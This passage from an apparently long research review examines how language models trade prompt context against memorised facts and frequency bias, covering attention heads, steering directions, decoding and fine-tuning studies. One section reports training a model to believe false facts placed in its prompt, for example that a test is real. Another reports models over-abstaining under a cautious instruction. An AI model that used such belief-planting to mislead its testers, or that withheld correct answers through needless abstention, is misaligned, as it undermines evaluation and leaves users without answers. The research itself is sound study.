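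None of this is direct evidence about frequency bias, because no one capital is the usual answer across countries. A head that promotes place names of all kinds might well promote common ones too, but the experiment couldn't have detected that.

### Heads that can support either answer

The division into memory heads and context heads turned out to be too simple. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed single heads from a small Gemma model under two kinds of conflict. In one, the prompt contained a lone false sentence about a capital. In the other, it contained a whole persuasive paragraph. The table shows by how many percentage points the probability of each answer changed when they removed each of four influential heads:

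| Head removed | Stated city, lone sentence | Stated city, paragraph | Remembered city, lone sentence | Remembered city, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

With the lone sentence, removing any of the four heads made the stated city more likely, so all four had been supporting memory, although the paper calls them "context heads". With the paragraph, two of them had been supporting the prompt instead. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry both memory and context, and that the balance depends on what a head receives from earlier layers. Jeripity Venkata likewise describes the split as one of dominant, not exclusive, functions. Fouilhé and colleagues warn that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably.

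Changes to several heads can also partly cancel each other out. When the prompt contained a false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently than when researchers tested them alone.

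To avoid this, Li and colleagues run the model twice. They first use only four examples to choose about five heads whose scaling has the same kind of effect in every type of conflict. They then run the model unchanged and save those heads' outputs. In the second run, on the same prompt, they add scaled copies of the saved outputs at the same places, so the corrections come from a run that no intervention has disturbed.

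The test covered six kinds of fact, with false paragraphs in the prompt and the true answer as the target. With two runs, average accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.4% for the Gemma model and from 0.2% to 83.0% for Llama 2 7B. On Gemma, a one-run version reached 52.7%, and an earlier method that removes attention heads reached 42.4%.

Li and colleagues chose the heads using only data on capitals, yet accuracy on athletes' sports rose from 0% to 91.9% in the Gemma model. Some heads therefore seem to affect recall or copying across many subjects, unlike the geographic head in Pythia.

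The method can also make the model follow the prompt more. On five tests of this, the Gemma model's average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.2%. The largest gain, from 26.5% to 74.6%, was on giving a well-known proverb an unusual ending. The usual ending is both something the model remembers about the proverb and by far its most frequent continuation, so weakening either influence could explain this gain.

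A toy model helps explain how one head can do both jobs. In its second layer, a single head learns to copy a word from earlier in the text and also to recall facts about subjects. When the text calls for both, the head produces the remembered fact if

e^C₂ × C₄ > e^C₁ × C₃

C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it turns each of these into an answer. If C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the copied word outweighs the remembered fact, 7.4 to 5.4. If more training on the fact raises C₄ to 3, the remembered fact outweighs the copied word, 8.2 to 7.4. So the same head can produce either answer. But every fact and every filler word is equally frequent in the toy model's training, so no value is more common than another, and the model can't be used to find where frequency bias would arise.

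### One direction for choosing a source

Even if no head is used only for recalling facts from memory, a model could have a simple signal that controls whether it answers from memory or from the prompt. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Llama 3.1 8B in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They trained the model on false statements followed by an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. The model was scored as correct on a statement and question only if it answered correctly under both instructions.

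To find where the instruction takes effect, they copied the outputs of attention layers from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model's answer. The answers appeared in the representation later. The remembered answer and the one stated in the prompt entered through partly different layers, although layer 24 was important for both.

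A "direction" is one fixed way of combining the numbers in a representation into a single value. At layer 16, Minder and colleagues searched for a direction whose value, when copied from one run to the other, would be enough to switch the answer. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand, to 6 for the prompt's answer or −6 for the model's own. The model got both answers right 83% of the time, compared with 95% when the prompt included the instruction.

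The same direction worked in the model without this extra training, which got both answers right 73% of the time. It failed completely in the base model unless the prompt included examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

The two biases are hard to separate mainly because "the model's own answer" means whatever the model would say without the context. That is a remembered value for a known country, but it would be the common value for an invented footballer. The direction also takes effect before either answer appears, so it selects a source but doesn't supply the answer. It could therefore control both biases even if they arise in different places.

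### Neurons that follow word frequency

Researchers have also found neurons, the single units in a feed-forward sublayer, that respond to how common words are. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) held each last-layer neuron in turn at its average activity and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then repeated the measurement while cancelling any change along a "frequency direction", which raises or lowers each token's score according to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. If the cancelling removed much of a neuron's effect, the neuron had been working through word frequency.

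They found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and in two Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. One of these neurons shifts the output towards overall token frequencies by *lowering* the scores of common tokens. This works because on average the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur. Removing this neuron could therefore make a bias towards common words worse.

However, a word's overall frequency differs from how common it is as the value of a particular attribute. Suppose "right" is three times as frequent as "left" in all text. A shift of 0.5 along the frequency direction then adds 0.5 × log 3, or about 0.55, to the log-odds of "right" over "left", whether the question is about a footballer's foot or a turn at a junction. The information that most footballers are right-footed has to come from somewhere else, so these neurons can account for only part of frequency bias.

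A model can store overall word frequency in a separate part of the network. In many models, the final step adds a fixed number, called a bias term, to each token's score regardless of the prompt. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, set these numbers to the logarithms of the token frequencies before training translation models. Models usually give correct words a higher probability when those words are common. When Meister and colleagues ignored the bias terms of a model trained this way, that trend reversed, so the rest of the network was no longer favouring common words. In models that started without this setting, the bias terms hardly changed during training, so those models encode word frequency elsewhere.

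Some neurons might strengthen both biases without being the source of either. Stolfo and colleagues also studied "entropy neurons", which change how confident a model is but have little effect on which token it ranks first. One in GPT-2 Small makes the model less confident when it repeats earlier text. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the prompt in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In terms of the footballer example, they lower *s*, the push of the prompt, which makes the model more likely to give either a remembered value or a common one.

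### Facts and co-occurrence in different layers

The most direct claim that a model stores two kinds of knowledge in different places comes from the experiment on Andoria and its invented capital, Copperton. After fine-tuning the model, Zhang and colleagues reset its weights to their earlier values one layer at a time, once starting from the first layer and once from the last. They recorded when the model could no longer answer simple questions and multiple-choice questions.

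In models trained on direct statements, answering simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of the layers. In models trained on the indirect passages, both tasks depended on the lowest third. The results were similar in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 7B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence statistics are stored in the middle layers and factual associations in the lower ones.

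They used this finding to improve learning. After training Llama 3 8B on direct statements, they reset the upper two thirds of its layers and trained it again, which raised its accuracy on two-step questions from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lower layers from the start gave 40.5%, apparently because the model then learned the co-occurrences in those layers instead. Where the model stores co-occurrences therefore depends on which layers training can change. The experiment covered only fine-tuning on 20 invented countries and their capitals, so facts from the original training could be stored in different layers.

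More importantly, both kinds of knowledge in this experiment are about a particular entity. "Copperton" co-occurs with "Andoria", not with countries in general. The experiment therefore divides the specific part of the earlier log-odds split in two and does not test the shared part, where frequency bias belongs.

### An experiment that could decide

The best evidence for separate mechanisms is that pushing a model towards its prompt made it less accurate on tasks where common answers cause many of the errors. A different group, Zhang and colleagues, applied the context-prior direction to Llama 3 8B on two such tasks, counting and acronyms. Accuracy fell a little on counting and by more than two thirds on acronyms. If a single mechanism produced both biases, accuracy should have risen.

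The failure is weak evidence because it is one null result on one model, and it has several other possible explanations. Minder and colleagues found that the direction works best when the model can copy its answer from the prompt, but a row of 23 letters doesn't contain the number 23. The scaling factor may also have been wrong. In the original work, positive values make the model favour the prompt, whereas the counting study lists a factor of −1. The two groups may define the factor differently, and other settings only lowered accuracy, but the study reports no check that the direction made this model accept false statements about capitals. Removing the direction for overall word frequency didn't fix the errors either, even though that method targets frequency.

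The two biases may also involve the same attention head but differ in what it attends to, as in Ghosal and colleagues' simplified model, which has a single attention layer.

A better test would measure both biases in one model, using prompts that state values the model can copy. The earlier example of musicians' instruments would work if the prompts described both known trumpeters and invented musicians as playing either the guitar or the harp.

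If the influences add up on the log-odds scale, researchers can cancel out the prompt's influence, *s*, by averaging. For invented musicians, the log-odds of "guitar" against "harp" are *f* + *s* when the prompt states "guitar" and *f* − *s* when it states "harp". The average is *f*, the influence of the common value. To get *m*, the influence of memory, researchers can take the log-odds of "trumpet" against "harp" for a known trumpeter whose prompt states "harp", and subtract the same log-odds for invented musicians whose prompts also state "harp".

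Using half of the musicians, the researchers would look for the heads, neurons or directions whose removal lowers *m* most, and separately for those whose removal lowers *f* most. They would then remove each set in turn and measure both pulls on the other half. With invented numbers, separate mechanisms would give a pattern like this:

| Parts removed | Pull of memory (*m*) | Pull of the common value (*f*) |
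|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Those chosen to lower *m* | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Those chosen to lower *f* | 1.9 | 0.2 |

If removing either set lowered both pulls by a similar proportion, they would probably share a mechanism. The researchers need to do both removals because, if they removed only the parts chosen to lower *m* and *f* didn't change, *f* might just be hard to change by any method. The counting result has the same problem.

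Removing the same number of random parts from the same layers would show how much of the change is general damage. The test should also include both lone sentences and persuasive paragraphs, since a head's effect can reverse between them. The two influences could well arise in different early layers but pass through the same later heads. Removing early parts would then weaken only one influence, while removing the later heads would weaken both.

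## Which remedies work against which influence?

In the footballer example, replacing the player's name should lower *m*, the influence of memory, but not *f*, the influence of the common value. Instructions and context-aware decoding should help against both biases because they strengthen *s*, the influence of the prompt. The effect of fine-tuning depends on which answers the training examples reward.

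### Replacing the name

When McKenna and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, memory influenced the answers less, but word frequency influenced them as much as before. Replacing a name also removes information that the model may need, such as whether the name refers to a person or a company. Wang, Mo and colleagues therefore defined each placeholder with examples in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023). In one case, they told GPT-3.5 that Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99 and asked whether, in this context, he is a founder or a visitor. It answered "founder". They then replaced both names with placeholders and added that the person could be any of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Steve Jobs, and the company any of Google, Microsoft and Meta. GPT-3.5 then answered "visitor".

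Defined placeholders lowered GPT-3.5's memorisation ratio by up to 17.6 percentage points on questions about relations like this one. Without a definition, models could easily fail to answer at all. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller model, with names completely masked, its score on ordinary test sentences fell from 71.1 to 61.4. Masking also brought no improvement on a test set chosen to differ from the training data, where the model scored 61.9, compared with 62.3 without masking.

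Hiding the name does not remove frequency bias, and a definition can even change which value the bias favors. If the examples used to define a footballer are Lionel Messi, Diego Maradona and Mohamed Salah, all left-footed, they suggest a group in which "left" is common. Examples that differ on the attribute in question are safer.

### Telling the model to use only the prompt

An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply, and there is evidence that it works against both biases. Telling models to use only the document nearly eliminated overrides in Jeripity Venkata's test, and a similar instruction greatly improved Llama 3 8B's counting.

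Telling a model to ignore its own beliefs works less well when it has to interpret a longer passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) found questions on which a model consistently held one view, then gave it passages that agreed with this view, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might believe that boulders caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one is an alien dance party. Even when told to ignore its own beliefs, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its view. Contradictions made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence out of the passage, so they could evidently find the statement.

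In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) compared the effects of the instruction and the passage in six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They replaced "Answer the question using the passage" with an instruction to ignore the passage and, separately, replaced the passage with one about something else. For the median model, changing the passage shifted the log-odds between the passage's answer and the memorised one 7.3 times as far as changing the instruction did. Changing the instruction still shifted the log-odds by 1.4 to 8.4, depending on the model, and even a shift of 1.4 changes the odds by a factor of about four. That is enough to decide a close case, but an instruction can't make up for a passage that has little influence on the model.

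### Subtracting the answer without context

Context-aware decoding changes how a program picks words from the model's output. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each token, once with the context and once without. Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and they combine the two scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

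They then convert the adjusted scores to probabilities in the usual way. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 means no correction. They used α = 1 for conflicts between prompt and memory.

The same formula applies to the log-odds between two answers. In the example of the known right-footed player whom a table lists as left-footed, *s* = 1 and *f* = *m* = 0.6. With the table, the log-odds of "left" against "right" are 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model gives "left" a probability of 45%. Without the table, the log-odds are −1.2. Context-aware decoding with α = 1 gives 2 × (−0.2) + 1.2 = 0.8, which raises the probability of "left" to 69%.

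In general, if the influences add up, the adjusted log-odds are

(1 + α)(*s* − *f* − *m*) + α(*f* + *m*) = (1 + α)*s* − *f* − *m*

The method multiplies the prompt's effect and leaves both biases unchanged. It also doesn't distinguish between them, because the formula uses only their sum. For an invented player with *f* = 1.2 and *m* = 0, the log-odds are again −0.2 with the table, −1.2 without it and 0.8 after the correction.

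Changing the second run could make the correction more selective. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), the behaviour of such methods depends on what differs between the runs. If the second run asks about an invented player, again without a table, its log-odds are −*f*. Subtracting them from the original −0.2 removes only frequency bias, leaving *s* − *m*. Subtracting the difference between the real and the invented player's log-odds, both without a table, removes only world-knowledge bias, leaving *s* − *f*. Both results assume that the influences add up, and they would need testing on real models.

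Shi and colleagues reported large gains on models from 2023. When a passage contained a swapped name, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. When told to end a well-known saying with an unusual word, such as "Better late than early", its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. However, accuracy on unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, so some of the gain did not come from overriding memory. Neither test isolates frequency bias, because the swapped names compete with remembered answers and familiar sayings involve both biases.

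More recent models gain less from context-aware decoding. In the six models that Lee and colleagues tested, it raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the models' memory and lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. On the ordinary passages, 7.1% of the answers that had been correct became wrong.

This could happen, for example, when a passage supports the right answer but also mentions other candidates. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 99% without the passage and 95% with it. The formula amplifies this small drop, so with α = 1 the probability falls to about 78%.

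The adjustment can also give too much weight to very unlikely words. With α = 1, a word's adjusted weight is the square of its probability with the context, divided by its probability without the context. An answer whose probability rises from 0.3 without the context to 0.6 with it gets a weight of 1.2. A word that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand gets 1.0, almost as much, although it is still very unlikely. Many versions therefore consider only words that are reasonably probable with the context.

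Lee and colleagues reduced the damage by using two comparison runs, one with the opposite instruction and one with an unrelated passage. They gave the first comparison twice the weight of the second because the instruction matters mainly when the passage and memory disagree. This raised scores by 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and made only 3.7% of correct answers wrong. The method separates two parts of the prompt but still does not distinguish memory from frequency bias.

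### Seven techniques on three kinds of passage

A fair comparison needs passages the model should ignore as well as passages it should follow. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim et al., 2025) tested seven techniques on up to nine models with three kinds of passage. *Gold* passages support the correct answer, *conflicting* passages contradict that answer or the model's memory, and *irrelevant* passages don't help with the question. A model scores on gold and conflicting passages by giving the passage's answer, and on irrelevant ones by keeping the answer it gave without any passage.

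The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct on two of the three datasets. CounterFact has single sentences, mostly about capitals, while NQ has paragraphs from Wikipedia.

| Technique | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | NQ, conflicting | NQ, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 84.5% | 65.0% | 31.0% |
| Best of 12 prompts | 98.6% | 35.3% | 66.7% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.3% | 81.0% | 52.7% | 48.1% |
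| Model checks the passage and its own answer | 11.6% | 100.0% | 52.2% | 73.3% |
| Removing "memory" heads | 84.0% | 54.1% | 64.4% | 26.9% |
| Removing "context" heads | 27.6% | 82.8% | 66.1% | 30.9% |
| COIECD (a decoding method) | 9.1% | 90.6% | 60.1% | 40.8% |
| ACD (a decoding method) | 11.5% | 96.9% | 62.1% | 44.6% |

On CounterFact, every technique that made this model much more faithful to conflicting sentences also made it more easily misled by irrelevant ones. A better prompt had the largest effect, but CounterFact's default prompt contained no instructions. On NQ, where the default prompt already had instructions and examples, searching for a better one changed little. Hagström and colleagues suspect that some techniques only make up for poor prompts. Averaged across the models, the techniques' overall gains were near zero on NQ and on the third dataset, which contains claims to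 fact-check.

When the model first had to judge whether a passage was relevant, it rejected all the irrelevant sentences but also many conflicting ones. Models often classed a sentence as irrelevant on the grounds that it was false, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore their own memory.

The benchmark includes COIECD and ACD, which are later variants of context-aware decoding, but not the original method. It also provides little evidence about frequency bias, because CounterFact consists mostly of capitals that a model has memorised.

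### Why more fine-tuning can make things worse

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what prompts ask, reduces overrides only at first. During tuning, they repeatedly tested Llama2-7B on prompts that contradicted its knowledge. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The pattern was the same in two other model families and with two other instruction datasets.

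The explanation lies in the training examples, some of which contain facts that the model can get only from the context, such as which instrument someone called Emmy played. Others contain facts it has already memorized, such as that Einstein played the violin. Early in training, the model makes large errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting them shifts its attention to the context. Once it has learned to use the context, those errors shrink. Most of the remaining improvement then comes from examples like Einstein's, which the model can answer a little better by also using the name. This shifts its attention back towards the name, so it relies more on memorized facts. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model with one attention layer.

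They also ruled out some simpler explanations. The drop remained after they removed training examples that mentioned the countries and capitals in one of the tests, and even when every training example included a context. It almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of these examples that the model could most easily answer without the context.

In the experiments on capitals, instruction tuning made some models follow the prompt more and others less. This might be partly because the developers stopped tuning at different points on the curve, although differences in the training data would also explain it.

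A more direct approach is to add examples with false facts to the training data. When Goyal and colleagues added altered question-and-passage pairs equal to 10% of the original dataset, the model followed altered biographies of real people more often. But it got no better at giving well-known quotes an unusual ending, and its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%.

The biographies test world-knowledge bias, while the quotes test a mix of world-knowledge and frequency bias. But the quotes also look much less like the added examples, so comparing the two doesn't prove that fine-tuning on false facts fails to correct frequency bias. The entailment experiments give stronger evidence, because similar training weakened attestation bias but strengthened relative frequency bias. Fine-tuning can correct frequency bias when it targets the task directly, as it did for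 counting. Changing the pretraining data can also help, since it affects how much a model relies on its prompt.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) took this much further, for a different purpose. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false during a test, such as that the test is real. The usual method is to train a new model for each false fact. Sutradhar and Roger instead tried to make one model that believes whatever its prompt lists as a fact.

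They generated thousands of false facts and had other models write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat each one as true. They then trained Qwen3-8B to produce these documents, with the matching fact at the start of each prompt inside a special "facts" tag. Finally, they put new false facts in the tag and asked about them. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. (An appendix gives about 0.54 for 100 facts when it excludes answers that cite the prompt, so the main figures for the trained models may include some that do.)

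An answer counts as belief only if it treats the false fact as true and never mentions the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. The original model's 0.09 therefore doesn't mean that it rejected 91% of the false facts. In a separate test with 80 false facts, it went along with the fact in 30% of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

For someone querying a football database, "According to the table, he is left-footed" would be an ideal answer, yet it would score zero here. The score therefore rose to 0.86 partly because the trained model follows the fact more often and partly because it less often says where the fact came from. In the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, training only slightly reduced how often the model cited the source. After training, it acted on about 90% of the facts, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

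Some of the facts, such as light travelling more slowly than sound, contradicted what the model had learned in training. Others described events after the end of its training data, such as the discovery of a new force in March 2026. On questions that required using the fact, the trained model came close to models trained on a single fact for most of the contradictory facts, but fell short for the later events. The score therefore seems to measure more than resistance from memory, since there was no remembered fact to overcome there. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model had learned nothing about those events in training, so it attributed them to the prompt.

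Memory still mattered, since the most blatant falsehoods were hard to instil and the model gave them up more easily when challenged. On another set of facts, the trained model stuck to the false version in 47% of conversations after the user objected twice, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Sutradhar and Roger see their method as a research tool rather than something for models in public use.

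### When following the prompt is the mistake

A model that always follows its prompt will also repeat false statements from a document in it. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured this on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. They changed the answer in a document by varying amounts, for example multiplying a dose by anything from 0.1 to 10. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both followed the document about 90% of the time, so a model can resist false documents better without rejecting more true ones.

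Models followed a document less often when its value was further from the truth, and when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues used this in a remedy that compared a model's answers with and without the document and kept the one with the higher average token probability. This improved overall accuracy, though models also kept more of their own wrong answers. Frequency bias could easily make this method choose the wrong answer, since a model may assign 80% probability to an invented player being right-footed just because most players are.

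Newer models have the same difficulty. In another part of *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues told models to answer only from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of the questions correctly when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When models were supposed to use the contradictory passage, adding an explanation to it helped, and repeating the passage helped at least as much. When they were supposed to ignore the passage, adding an explanation hurt them, and repeating the passage apparently did less harm.

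A more careful instruction could tell the model when to trust the passage. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on six open models, using multiple-choice questions with an "insufficient information" option. Some passages were false, and others were true but answered a slightly different question, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asked about 2015. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a passage, a false passage alone led them to the wrong answer 75.4% of the time, and a true but inapplicable one 29.3% of the time.

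Under the instruction, the models were to use only passages that applied to the question, not correct those passages from memory, and choose "insufficient information" if no passage applied or if passages conflicted. When the passages did not apply, the share of misled answers fell to 15.1%. But correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models chose "insufficient information" 77.9% of the time instead of 12.2%. The models were following the instruction, but a user who just wants the right answer is worse off.

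The instruction also lowered accuracy when the passage was correct, from 98.7% to 91.3%. With a false passage alone, the instruction required the models to give the passage's answer, but the share of cases in which they did so fell from 75.4% to 69.4%. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, misled answers and abstentions together, because a remedy can reduce misled answers just by increasing abstentions.
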